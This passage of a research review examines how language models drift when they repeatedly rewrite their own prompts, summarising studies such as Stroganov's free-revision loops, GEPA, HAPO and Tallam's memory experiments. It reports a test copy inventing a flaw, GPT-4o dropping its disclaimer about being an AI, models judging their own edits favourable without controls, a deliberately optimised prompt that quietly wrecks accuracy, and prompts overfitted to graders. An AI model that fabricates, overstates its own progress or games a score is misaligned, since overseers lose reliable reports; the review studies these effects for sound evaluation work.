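Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, use nearly the same calculation for chains of models that pass a text along. They ran 20 starting texts through 50 rounds, five times each, and measured properties such as length and positivity. They then fitted the final value to the initial one:

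final = I + s × initial

A slope s of 1 means that the starting differences remain unchanged, and a slope of 0 means that every chain ends at the same value. The attractor is the value at which the line predicts no change, I / (1 − s). In the forecasting example, s is 10/60, or about 0.17, which equals the slope of change plus one.

The following outcomes, all with a baseline of 60%, show why one number is not enough.

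| End of the loop that began at 20% | End of the loop that began at 80% | Slope of change | Average change | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | −0.83 | +10 | Return to the prior |
| 85% | 95% | −0.83 | +40 | Convergence away from the prior |
| 5% | 95% | +0.50 | 0 | Entrenchment |
| 35% | 95% | 0 | +15 | Equal push in one direction |

The first two rows have the same slope and differ only in their baseline. Loops that converge on 90% might share a bias that revision introduces, such as a preference for decisive wording, or revision might have uncovered something missing from the plain answer.

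Convergence on the baseline is not always harmful. Here, the loops removed most of the slant in the seeds. But the agreement between the two loops is not independent support for 60%, because the model would have given that answer at the start.

Two loops also provide very little evidence, because a straight line always fits two points exactly. A reliable test would need many questions or many seeds, with several runs of each.

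### Controls

A sound test of a self-revision loop needs at least four controls:

- Run the seed prompt repeatedly without revising it. The spread of these answers shows how much movement to expect from chance alone. The models in Stroganov's study never considered this. He searched 631 of their notes on their own revisions and found none that treated a test result as possibly due to chance.
- Start loops from opposed seeds, and from a neutral one. Loops that all start in the same place may end together simply because they have not gone far.
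- Put a prompt written by someone else through the same loop, matched for length and stance. If the model treats it differently from its own, self-preference may be part of the cause. Xu and colleagues made a related comparison by having models rate another system's translations before and after paraphrasing them.
- Hold the evidence fixed, with the same documents in every round and no searching. Otherwise a change of view may be a reasonable response to something new.

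A run with fixed evidence cannot show whether the loop would respond to good new evidence. To test this, researchers could introduce a strong new finding halfway through a separate run and measure how much the answers change.

### When a model measures the drift

Most of the stronger measures depend on a language model to rate stance, label statements or pick the better answer. This can make the test circular, because a rater that shares the reviser's bias may rate a slanted prompt as neutral and a move toward the shared view as an improvement. In Stroganov's blind comparisons, the judge was always the model under study. Claude models also did much of the labelling, and two of the six models he studied were Claude models.

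For one set of labels, he had the coder read each prompt in isolation and copy out a passage supporting each label. He found that 91% of these passages matched the prompt word for word. This check guards against invented evidence, but a coder can quote accurately and still misjudge the slant.

He also tested one judge, which decided whether passages in the prompts promoted harm. He added eight passages he had written himself, five harmful and three benign, and the judge classified all eight correctly. A similar test for drift would use passages slanted in both directions, with slants ranging from obvious to slight, because a judge that detects an obvious slant may still miss a change from "how far" to "how fast".

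He et al. compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.88, and they concluded that judge bias was highly unlikely to explain their results. But raters can correlate closely and still share a bias. If all of them added ten points to every rating, the correlations would stay the same. That constant bias would matter little because it cancels when the starting rating is subtracted from the final one. But if the raters favored confident wording and the loop made the text more assertive each round, the bias would not cancel, and it would look like drift in the model's view.

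Human ratings would be a more independent check, especially if the raters disagree about the question and see the versions in random order. The two people in this study rated only 20 and 18 problems.

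## Experiments in which models rewrite their own instructions freely

A model's own tendencies should show most clearly when it repeatedly revises its prompt without being told what a good prompt looks like. Stroganov ran each of his six models this way nine times, starting from a blank system prompt. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI, and Gemini-3 Pro from Google. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, and all four companies have released newer models since.

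Stroganov split the nine runs evenly among three directives. Under the freedom directive, he assigned no goal and told the models that they could choose to do nothing. Under the happiness directive, he asked for a version of the model that was itself happier, whatever the effect on users. Under the improvement directive, he made an open-ended request for a better version. All three directives allowed the model to stop whenever it saw no reason to go on.

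The system prompts were blank, but training had already turned all six models into assistants, and the companies that run them may add instructions that an outside researcher cannot see. Some of the differences between the models could come from those instructions.

### When the models stopped

Each of the two Claude models signaled that it was finished in all nine of its runs, and 14 of those 18 runs ended within three rounds. GPT-4o signaled that it was finished in one of its nine runs.

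| Model | Stopped: freedom | Stopped: happiness | Stopped: improvement | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
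| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Stroganov wanted to know whether the runs would stop on their own if allowed more than 20 rounds, so he let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to round 101, and it still had not stopped. The model's note for the hundredth version described new "crisis de-escalation frameworks" and "proactive wellness check-ins", although no test had shown that the previous version lacked them.

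He concludes that whether a run stops depends mainly on the model and secondarily on the directive. That holds for the Claude models, which always stopped, and for GPT-4o, which almost never did. But the directive made a large difference to the other four models taken together. Without the Claude models, 9 of 12 freedom runs stopped, compared with 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs. Asking for a better version implies that something is left to improve, and this is usually what people ask for when they have a model refine a prompt.

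Each combination of model and directive had only three runs, so a single different outcome would change a rate by 33 percentage points. Grok-4's three improvement runs also ended at round 18 or 19 because they hit a technical limit on text length, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped later.

Models that stopped early also tended to reject more of their drafts, though the connection is loose. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 88 drafts and kept 25, while GPT-4o wrote 252 and kept 243. In several runs, Opus wrote questions about whether it was improving things "or rearranging deck chairs". Gemini-3 Pro rejected more than twice the share of drafts that Grok-4 did, but it stopped in only two runs, compared with six for Grok-4.

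Stopping early limits how far a prompt can drift, but it doesn't help if the first draft is already slanted. Rejecting drafts may not help either, because choosing among drafts can strengthen a bias that the writer and the judge share, as in the earlier calculation with two drafts. Opus wrote about three and a half drafts for every one it kept, but Stroganov's experiment had no way to detect whether this selection strengthened a bias.

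### The tests the models set themselves

Under the improvement directive, 78% of GPT-4o's test conversations were routine requests for help. In 531 conversations, it never tested the same question on two versions of its prompt. GPT-5.1 did so once in 237 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 13 times in 122. A model that sees only the new prompt's answer can tell whether that answer is good, but has little basis for calling it better than what the old prompt would have produced.

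The models also differed in how often they challenged the copy they were testing. Under this directive, GPT-4o held 162 test conversations with more than one question and did not challenge the copy's reply in any of them, while Opus challenged the copy in seven of its nine such conversations. In one of its happiness runs, GPT-4o asked what brought the copy joy, how the copy handled challenges, and whether it found a balance of mindfulness and playfulness effective. The copy answered each question cheerfully, and GPT-4o moved on to the next.

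One of Opus's conversations shows how a bias could enter through criticism. Opus asked a copy running on the draft prompt what it would change. The copy replied that the word "sycophancy", meaning the habit of flattering users, appeared several times and was perhaps overemphasized. Opus pointed out that the word did not appear in the prompt, and the copy admitted that it had made the criticism up. The copy already had a worry about flattery, presumably from its training, and presented it as a fault in the text. A less careful tester would have rewritten the prompt to fix this nonexistent fault, and the rewrite would have reflected the model's existing concerns.

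That was a single exchange, and Opus caught the mistake. GPT-4o's style of testing would probably have missed it, because none of its follow-up questions examined an earlier answer.

Another problem is that a copy may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. GPT-5.1 used the word "prompt" in two-thirds of its opening messages to copies, which was a strong hint that they were in a test. Gemini-3 Pro did so once in 861 conversations. Whether a model used the word did not predict whether it stopped, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also avoided the word and always stopped.

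### How the prompts changed

The loops that ran longest drifted in different ways. GPT-4o kept the structure of its prompt but changed the vocabulary, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", for example. Grok-4, under the improvement directive, kept almost all its wording and added to a list of good causes, including sustainability, equity, privacy and mental health. In one run, a 78-word sentence grew into a 212-word list. Grok-4 could keep adding causes because each one was easy to add and hard to object to.

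GPT-5.1's happiness prompts grew as it added permissions, such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work". By round 20, one had grown from about 400 words to 2,813. By contrast, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's happiness prompts grew from 269 words to 371, then shrank over four rounds to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet cut the instructions on how to carry out its values as unnecessary. It reported no loss of ability compared with the 50-word version, but it had written and judged the tests itself.

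The models mostly did not change conclusions about disputed facts. The closest case was GPT-4o under the happiness directive. The third and fourth versions of its prompt contained the disclaimer "As an AI, I don't experience emotions in the human sense". By the tenth version, GPT-4o had removed every reference to being an AI, and in the last it described finding "deep joy" in "the boundless dance of existence". It had received no new evidence about its emotions between those versions.

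Stroganov had asked for a happier model, so the push came at least partly from his directive, but the directive did not require the models to drop the disclaimer. After 20 rounds under the same directive, one of GPT-5.1's final prompts still included the statement "You are an AI system, not a sentient being." GPT-4o seems to have removed a factual qualification because it conflicted with the requested tone. A model asked to make an assessment more decisive might remove qualifications for a similar reason, although none of these runs involved an assessment.

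### Signs of an attractor

Stroganov tested whether each model tended to arrive at its own kind of prompt by calculating the Jaccard similarity between every pair of the 54 final prompts, using the same 14 groups of value words as in his baseline test. The similarity averaged 0.59 for pairs by the same model and 0.48 for pairs by different models.

He then shuffled the model names among the prompts 5,000 times and recalculated the overlap among prompts that shared a name. The shuffled average was 0.49, and the real figure was more than 12 standard deviations higher, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, though the gap is modest. The overlap ranged from 0.77 among GPT-5.1's final prompts to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's happiness runs, one of which ended with the eight-word prompt.

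This agrees with the baseline test, in which all five models ended closest to their own unprompted values. Gemini-3 Pro was missing from that test because Google no longer offered it by then.

Both results suggest that the prompts reflect each model's own tendencies, but they do not show that revision moved the prompts toward those tendencies. All six models shared three values, clarity, curiosity and honesty, and each value appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. These values were already present in the first prompt the models wrote, so later revision cannot have introduced them.

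Calculating the overlap among the first prompts as well could show whether revision had any effect. If the loops converge, a given model's final prompts should be more alike than its first ones. Seed prompts that state different values would make a better test. *MicroVerse* (2026) comes closer to this with 25 simulated agents that each begin with a written profile and may revise a second copy of it. The program records the profiles at fixed intervals, so the sample does not depend on when an agent revises its profile. The findings reported so far are only descriptive.

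The words expressing values also changed after the first round. In 22 of Stroganov's 54 runs, the model dropped all the words in at least one of four core groups, which covered honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Six runs stopped after one prompt and had nothing to drop, so the share among the rest was almost half. The Claude models mostly lost these words by shortening their prompts, while GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro added and removed them at a fairly steady rate. A prompt that loses these words can still express the same value, such as by asking for honesty in other terms, but the turnover suggests that not every loop settles permanently.

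The runs showed some movement in a common direction. After the first round, the values that models added in the most runs were adaptability, safety and care, as one would expect from models trained to be considerate assistants. The same training may explain why none of the 134 prompts from the freedom runs contained hostile aims. Stroganov searched them for words connected with deception, domination and seeking power, then read every passage that mentioned harm, and found only instructions to avoid it or to support someone in a crisis. If loops do return to a model's tendencies, the quality of the result depends on those tendencies.

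For assessments of AI, the most relevant difference may be how often the models' rewritten prompts included an instruction to acknowledge uncertainty. This value appeared in six to nine of the nine runs for each Claude model and GPT-5.1, but in only one run each for GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. A prompt that leaves it out could well lead to more confident reports. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the values in these prompts, and it might detect humility more readily when another model phrases it the way Claude does. Stroganov also did not measure how confident the resulting answers were.

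The clearest sign of an attractor comes from Gemini-3 Pro's happiness runs, in which the prompt cycled through invented characters. In the first run, the Weaver appeared in versions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20. The Prism and the Resonance also recurred. Each new character began by criticising the one before. The Gardener, for example, objected that the Weaver's tapestry was dead because "It does not grow." In a later version, the complaint was that gardening involved too much responsibility.

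The first run ended on the Gardener, the second on Resonance and the third on "The Stellar Prism", so all three final prompts used characters from the same small set. The runs could not read each other's prompts, so the resemblance must come from the model or from the set-up they shared. The cycle within each run may have arisen simply because Gemini treated the previous character's strength as a weakness every time, so no character could last. All three runs began from the same blank prompt, and nobody has tested whether a loop that began with a different character would join the cycle.

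### Loops with no instruction to improve anything

A model can settle into a repeating text even when it isn't asked to revise a prompt. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (2024), Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues gave a model a text and used each reply as the next prompt, without setting a goal or selecting among the replies. The work belongs to artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computer programs, and the researchers wanted to know whether this process would produce texts that caused a model to reproduce them.

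Self-replicating texts did appear, which the researchers defined as texts that came back at least four times at regular intervals. Over 15 runs per model, the median time to produce one was 13 steps for a very small version of Qwen and 21 for TinyDolphin. Mistral took about 191 steps on average. It was the largest of the three, with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns in training), but is small by the standards of commercial models.

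In examples that the researchers chose by hand, TinyDolphin and Qwen each began with a string of random letters and numbers and ended up repeating polite offers of help. This looks like a return to the prior, since an assistant tends to offer help when a message gives it nothing to work with, but the researchers did not measure the models' priors.

Another of their examples began with the question "Will AI take over the world?" Mistral first replied that this was a matter of debate and depended on how people designed and used the technology. Three steps in, its reply expressed agreement with its own earlier output about prevention and careful development. By step 120, the text was "Ethical collaboration is vital to create an inclusive and responsible AI future", followed by a restatement. The previous reply was almost the same, with "essential" in place of "vital". The text no longer included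 the question or the statement that its answer was uncertain.

Mistral was replying to its previous message and was not asked to preserve the original question. A model that revises a prompt usually has the task in its context, which should slow this kind of loss. The example is also a single run of an old model, but it shows that a loop can turn an open question about AI into a settled-sounding position when each round asks only for a response to the last one.

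Some loops end less predictably. The researchers let all three models rewrite a shared pool of texts, starting with passages from a declaration of human rights in several languages. The pool became entirely English because TinyDolphin answered everything in English. After more than 900 messages, the models were discussing an error in the code for a web page. Web code was part of their training data, but someone who asked them directly about human rights would not have predicted this topic.

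### Whether the answers got better

In Stroganov's study, only the blind comparisons of old and new prompts test how the prompts affect a model's answers. The results look quite different when comparisons with a blank prompt are counted separately from those between two self-written prompts.

| Model | First prompt against none: better / worse / no clear difference | Later changes: better / worse / no clear difference |
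|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |
| Total | 9 / 5 / 2 | 9 / 11 / 40 |

The first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 won 7 of its 10 comparisons, but 5 of those wins came from the first prompt. It made only two later changes under the improvement directive, so there is very little evidence on whether its revisions helped.

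In 60 comparisons across all five models, later changes improved the answer 9 times and worsened it 11 times. GPT-4o and Grok-4 account for most of the cases with no clear difference. Without those two models, later changes improved the answer 5 times, worsened it 8 times and made no clear difference 9 times, so there is still no sign that revision helped.

GPT-5.1 did worst, with 3 wins and 8 losses when the two columns are combined. The judge usually preferred the older prompt's answer because it was shorter and more focused, while GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400. The result could be due to chance, since a fair coin deciding 11 comparisons would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time.

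GPT-5.1 had approved every one of these changes during the loop, but as a blind judge it rejected more of them than it endorsed. Self-preference cannot easily explain the difference, because it had written both prompts in most of the comparisons. A likelier reason is that during the loop it knew which version was new, had just argued for it, and almost never looked at the old prompt's answer to the same question. Like the other models, it also treated each test conversation as decisive and never considered that a result might be due to chance.

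All 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons, which ran from its first prompt to version 96, ended with no clear difference. The rewriting may have had no effect on its answers, or it may have changed them too gradually to detect, since Stroganov compared each version only with the next. Comparing the answers from the first version with those from version 101 would have helped to settle this. He leaves testing early prompts against late ones on standard benchmarks to future work.

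The judge also compared the answers on quality rather than checking them for slant, so it might report no difference if a revised prompt made an answer more confident without changing its clarity. The models had written the test questions themselves, and most were everyday requests, where a slant about AI had little chance to appear.

Claude does better than the other models in this study, and Stroganov discloses that Claude helped him write it. He says the judgements in the text are his own, and he has published the run logs so others can check the counts. The description of Claude's approach as "evidence-based minimalism" is more open to question because there were few later changes to examine.

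### Restoring the old prompt

Restoring the original prompt may not be enough to reverse drift if the model has also kept notes or memories from its time with the altered version. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, distinguishes five parts of an AI agent that can change: its original training, its later training as an assistant, its description of itself, its memory, and any further changes to its internal parameters. A person can easily read and restore the self-description, but the effects of a memory are harder to see, even when its contents can be read.

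In a small experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a description of itself as careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one of a model that was concise, decisive and sparing with caveats. Under the second description, the model went through scripted conversations in which users asked for speed, and it decided what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the first description and left the memory unchanged.

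He tested the model on five ambiguous workplace problems, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a customer's system. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive, with few caveats | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
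| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description removed only part of the change. Tallam measures what remained as a share of the original shift in decisiveness:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The same calculation for awareness of uncertainty gives (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8), or 0.94. The model had its cautious description back, but its answers showed almost as little awareness of uncertainty as before, so someone who read only the description would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

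The memories in this experiment were close to instructions. One scripted user asked the model to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, and another told it to "compress" any uncertainty. A model that stored these requests and later gave quick answers may have been doing what its users wanted. Tallam also didn't test the same requests with the model's original description, so the experiment cannot show how much the edited description influenced what the model stored. Because he wrote the edit himself, the experiment tested how the model recovered from a change and did not include a self-revision loop.

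He followed it with a larger test on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and 240 answers. This time, he measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave with its original description and no memory. The embedding distance after restoring the description was on average 0.78 times the distance before for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.80 times for Claude Haiku 4.5. That appears to confirm the first result in models from two companies.

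However, the memory in the second test was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared. It was the same whichever description the model had, so it could not contain any trace of the edit. The test therefore shows that 50 unrelated items in a model's context can change its answers a good deal, not that the effects of an edit persist. Tallam acknowledges that he cannot separate lasting effects of the edit from a general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger study with a condition that both restores the description and clears the memory.

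GPT-4o-mini's answers also became shorter, averaging 1,580 characters in the original condition and 575 after Tallam restored the description, probably because the model imitated the brevity of the stored items. He therefore gives less weight to a second measure, which counted changed characters. He also had no estimate of chance variation, because he compared each original answer only with itself. This matters more for Claude Haiku 4.5, since Anthropic does not let researchers fix the random choices its models make.

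*ContextEcho* (2026) reports a related problem in long programming sessions. Software often replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary to save space, but this did not reliably return a drifted model to its usual manner. The benchmark compared 23 models using sessions they had not produced themselves, so it did not test how far each model would drift over its own session.

Together with Tallam's first experiment, this gives some reason to look beyond the prompt when trying to reverse drift. In Stroganov's loop, for example, each round also began with a handover note from the previous round. If someone had restored an early prompt but kept the latest note, the model would still have read an argument for the changes they had just removed.

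## Experiments in which test scores guide the rewriting

In automatic prompt optimisation, software uses an outside score to choose which of a model's prompt wordings to keep. When a model revises its prompt freely, it has only its own assessment of the results to guide the changes.

*Learning from Prompt itself* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes several early methods. APE has a model generate many instructions, keeps those with high scores and samples new ones based on those. OPRO guides a model through successive improvements with a meta-prompt, a prompt about writing prompts. Promptbreeder evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, which varies and selects them over generations. In APE and OPRO the model mainly supplies candidates, while newer methods also have it study what went wrong.

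One newer method, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *GEPA*, works as follows:

1. Software splits the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set. It scores the seed prompt on the selection set and puts it in a pool.
2. Software draws a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback questions. It records the model's reasoning and answers, the scores, and any comments from the grader, such as an error message from a compiler.
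3. A model reads this record alongside the prompt, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new version.
4. Software runs the new version on the same batch. If the score rises, the new version joins the pool and software scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise software discards it.
5. When the budget runs out, the method returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

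The draw in step 2 favours variety. For each selection question, software lists the prompts with the best score. It removes any prompt that another prompt beats on at least one question and at least matches on all the others. It then draws one of the remaining prompts at random, weighted by the number of questions on which each has the best score. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the seed prompts averaged 48.8 and GEPA reached 61.3, while always revising the prompt with the highest overall score reached only 54.9. That strategy tended to find one good approach early and use the rest of its budget on unsuccessful attempts to refine it.

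The gains can be large when the seed prompt contains little information. For one step in a question-answering system, the seed prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's final prompt includes an instruction to write a query that finds whatever the first search missed, and an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago. With new prompts throughout the system, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on unseen questions rose from 38 to 69.

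The score determines whether such a loop improves or worsens the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to reward prompts that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. On 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% with a plain prompt to 10% with the harmful one. The harmful prompt still asked for the answer in the right format, but it mixed trivia into the instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils. A reviewer checking it for false or slanted statements could easily have approved it.

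### Models revising their own prompts

Stroganov's models had to invent their own tests. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) gave models real test results and the correct answers, but the models still gained little from revising their own prompts.

The researchers mainly wanted to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. They compared the trained model with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and its own untrained version on puzzles (Enigmata), difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and block-stacking plans (PlanBench). Each model wrote ten prompts per benchmark and saw ten of gpt-oss-20b's attempts before writing each one. The researchers then ran every prompt, showed it and the new attempts to the model that had written it, and asked for a better version.

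No model gained more than 3 points on any benchmark, except the untrained Qwen model, which gained about 9 on PlanBench. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because software could not read one of the ten starting prompts, which therefore counted as zero. The ten averaged about 22%, so the other nine averaged about 25%. Replacing the failed prompt with one as good as the others would account for about 2.5 of the 9 points.

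Opus made only small gains by revising its prompts, even though better prompts existed. On Enigmata, Opus's own prompts averaged 41.4%, while the trained model's averaged 51.6%.

In a companion experiment, every model revised the untrained model's prompts. The following accuracies after revision are the starting average plus the reported gain.

| Reviser | Enigmata: after revision | Enigmata: its own first prompts | BIG-Bench Extra Hard: after revision | BIG-Bench Extra Hard: its own first prompts |
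|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 40.3% | | 19.7% | |
| Trained Qwen 3.5 9B | 49.9% | 51.6% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1% | 44.8% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 22.2% |

All the revised prompts ended within about 3 points of what the same reviser had achieved from scratch. The trained model's result on Enigmata is the most informative, because it started furthest from that level. It seems a model can bring a weaker prompt up to roughly its own standard, but a prompt it wrote itself already meets that standard. It has probably fixed the faults it can recognise, and it diagnoses the remaining failures with the same knowledge and habits that produced them.

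This was a single round of revision, and the researchers used the new prompt whether or not it scored better. The prompts were also for a different model, so this was not a strict self-revision loop. Searching over many versions can improve results further. On PlanBench and the logic benchmark JustLogic, GEPA with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviser reached 50.8% and 65.5%, while prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in one attempt averaged 43.5% and 59.6%. Scores may therefore be more useful for selecting among revisions than as feedback on what to fix.

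### Losing what already worked

A revised prompt can fix some answers and break others, and a total score shows only the difference. Chen and colleagues measure the broken answers separately in a method called HAPO:

Retention = questions both prompts solve / questions the previous prompt solved

Drift = 1 − retention

They use "drift" only for this loss of previously correct answers, a much narrower meaning than cumulative change in a prompt. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the old prompt and 84 with the new one, but now misses 10 that it previously got right. The score has risen by 4 points, while retention is 70/80, or 87.5%, and drift is 12.5%.

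HAPO stops after 20 rounds, after three rounds in a row without a gain of more than 0.5%, or when drift exceeds 10%. It edits a prompt one segment at a time, which makes it easier to trace a loss to a particular edit than when a model rewrites the whole text. To choose a segment, software masks each one in turn and measures how the errors change.

The stopping rule could miss a slow decline because it compares each prompt only with the previous one. If each round lost 5% of the questions solved in the round before, and later prompts regained none of them, ten rounds would lose 40% of the questions the first prompt solved. The measure can also show drift when a prompt is no worse than the last. HAPO tests its prompts on a 3% sample of each task and lets the model's answers vary at random. If the old prompt solved eight questions, a chance error on one of them would produce a drift of 12.5%.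 Chen and colleagues report no drift values from their experiments, so it is unclear how often drift triggered the rule.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested the effect of adding the same general rules to prompts for two tasks, using Qwen 2.5. The rules raised the number of cases passed from 4 to 22 out of 30 on extracting data in a strict format, but lowered it from 26 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. An optimiser that scored only the extraction task would have kept the rules.

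Scoring all the tasks together might not have prevented this. Another prompt in the same experiment raised Qwen's total across three tasks from 50 to 65 out of 90, while passes on the document task fell from 26 to 16. The author wrote these prompts by hand and tested each case once on two small models, so the experiment shows that a revision can cause such losses but not how often revision loops do.

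Losses can also be sudden. Some systems prompt a model with its own notes on what it has learned and have it rewrite them after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined one such system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

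They call this context collapse. It is a single case, but the mechanism resembles the bottleneck in iterated learning, where anything the next learner does not see is lost. To prevent collapse, they store the notes as separate numbered items. A model proposes additions and corrections, and ordinary software merges them, so no single rewrite can erase everything.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a brevity bias, in which optimisers drift toward short, generic prompts. They cite earlier work in which repeated optimisation of prompts for testing software kept producing nearly the same instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". This looks like an attractor, and it arose even though scores guided the rewriting. Agrawal and colleagues, however, see short prompts as an advantage and found that better optimisers tended to produce them. The right length probably depends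 on the task. The method in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) varied the length from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

### What a score leaves free

An outside score constrains only the features of a prompt that affect the score, so other features can drift. For example, one prompt that the trained Qwen model wrote for BIG-Bench Extra Hard forbids "I think", "probably", "likely" and "maybe" under the heading "NO GUESSING". It ends with an instruction to assume that every problem is solvable.

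On this benchmark, the rule doesn't lower the score as long as the answer is right. The grader checks only the final line, so a confident wrong answer gets the same score as a hesitant one. The rule may help by discouraging the model from giving up early. The same prompt would be a poor starting point for assessing what AI systems can do, where "probably" is often the accurate word and some questions have no answer yet. A test can also score uncertainty, as JustLogic does by including "uncertain" among its three possible answers.

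A rewrite can also introduce slant along with a useful change. GEPA accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, so if one new sentence fixes the answer format and another presupposes that AI is advancing quickly, it keeps both when the score rises. Nothing in the test would then remove the slant, just as the outside check used by Ren and colleagues left a planted bias in place. No experiment described here measured how often this happens when scores guide prompt revision.

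Testing one segment at a time would reduce the problem, since software could drop any sentence that didn't raise the score. This testing would not remove slant from the sentences that did raise it.

Some related evidence comes from *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B revised its answers for up to 20 rounds. Its scores rose by 18.3% on code and 16.8% on mathematics, but by only 3.8% on questions that test truthfulness. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules occurred on the truthfulness questions, and most involved fabrication or overconfidence. The paper gives both 27.5% and 91.5% as the share of tasks that converged, so its figures call for caution. The smaller gain on truthfulness is still plausible, because a fluent falsehood can be harder to detect than code that fails its tests.

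### Overfitting

When an optimiser keeps the prompt with the highest test score, it selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose it tries 50 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. If the prompts' scores were independent, the best would be expected to score about 71%, but it would score only about 60% on new questions. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores are correlated and the effect is smaller. A longer run still gives the optimiser more chances to find a prompt that scores well by luck.

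Overfitting also happens when a prompt picks up features of the test that do not matter elsewhere. In one of HAPO's examples, a model counts things in images. The average grade rose from 28.8 to 67.9 as revisions added a sample of the accepted answers, "['2', 'two', 'twice']", and an instruction to match the target options strictly. Much of the gain could have come from giving answers in the form the grader accepted, and the model may have become no better at counting.

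Testing prompts on new questions can reveal overfitting. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, Qwen3 8B scored 36.9% with the seed prompt. It scored 28.2% with a prompt from a version of GEPA that also merges good prompts, and 30.4% with one produced by always revising the top scorer. The seed stayed in the pool throughout, so each winning prompt must have done at least as well as the seed on the selection questions, and the loss appeared only on the new ones. Standard GEPA's prompt did slightly better than the seed. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the merging version's low score to the timing of the merges.

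Optimised prompts do often generalise. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six benchmarks by 9 points. They must have contained useful information about the tasks, because GPT-4.1 Mini was not used to choose them.

Testing a prompt on fresh questions reveals overfitting only if they differ from the old questions in the features the prompt has overfitted to. If every question comes from the same benchmark, a prompt can do well on the fresh ones and still fail on the questions that users ask.

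### Where the verdict comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested their own method and Dynamic Cheatsheet with and without correct answers. Each method built up notes while DeepSeek-V3.1 worked through two financial benchmarks, one on labelling terms and one on calculations. With the correct answers, both methods raised accuracy above its starting level on both benchmarks. Without them, accuracy fell below that level in three of the four cases. On calculations, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it from 67.5% to 62.5%, while Zhang and colleagues' method raised it to 78.5%.

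Feedback from running code can guide the rewriting even without an answer key. On AppWorld, the method raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2% without correct answers, and to 59.4% with them. Without the answers, the model could still see whether its code ran, and its own preferences could not change that result.

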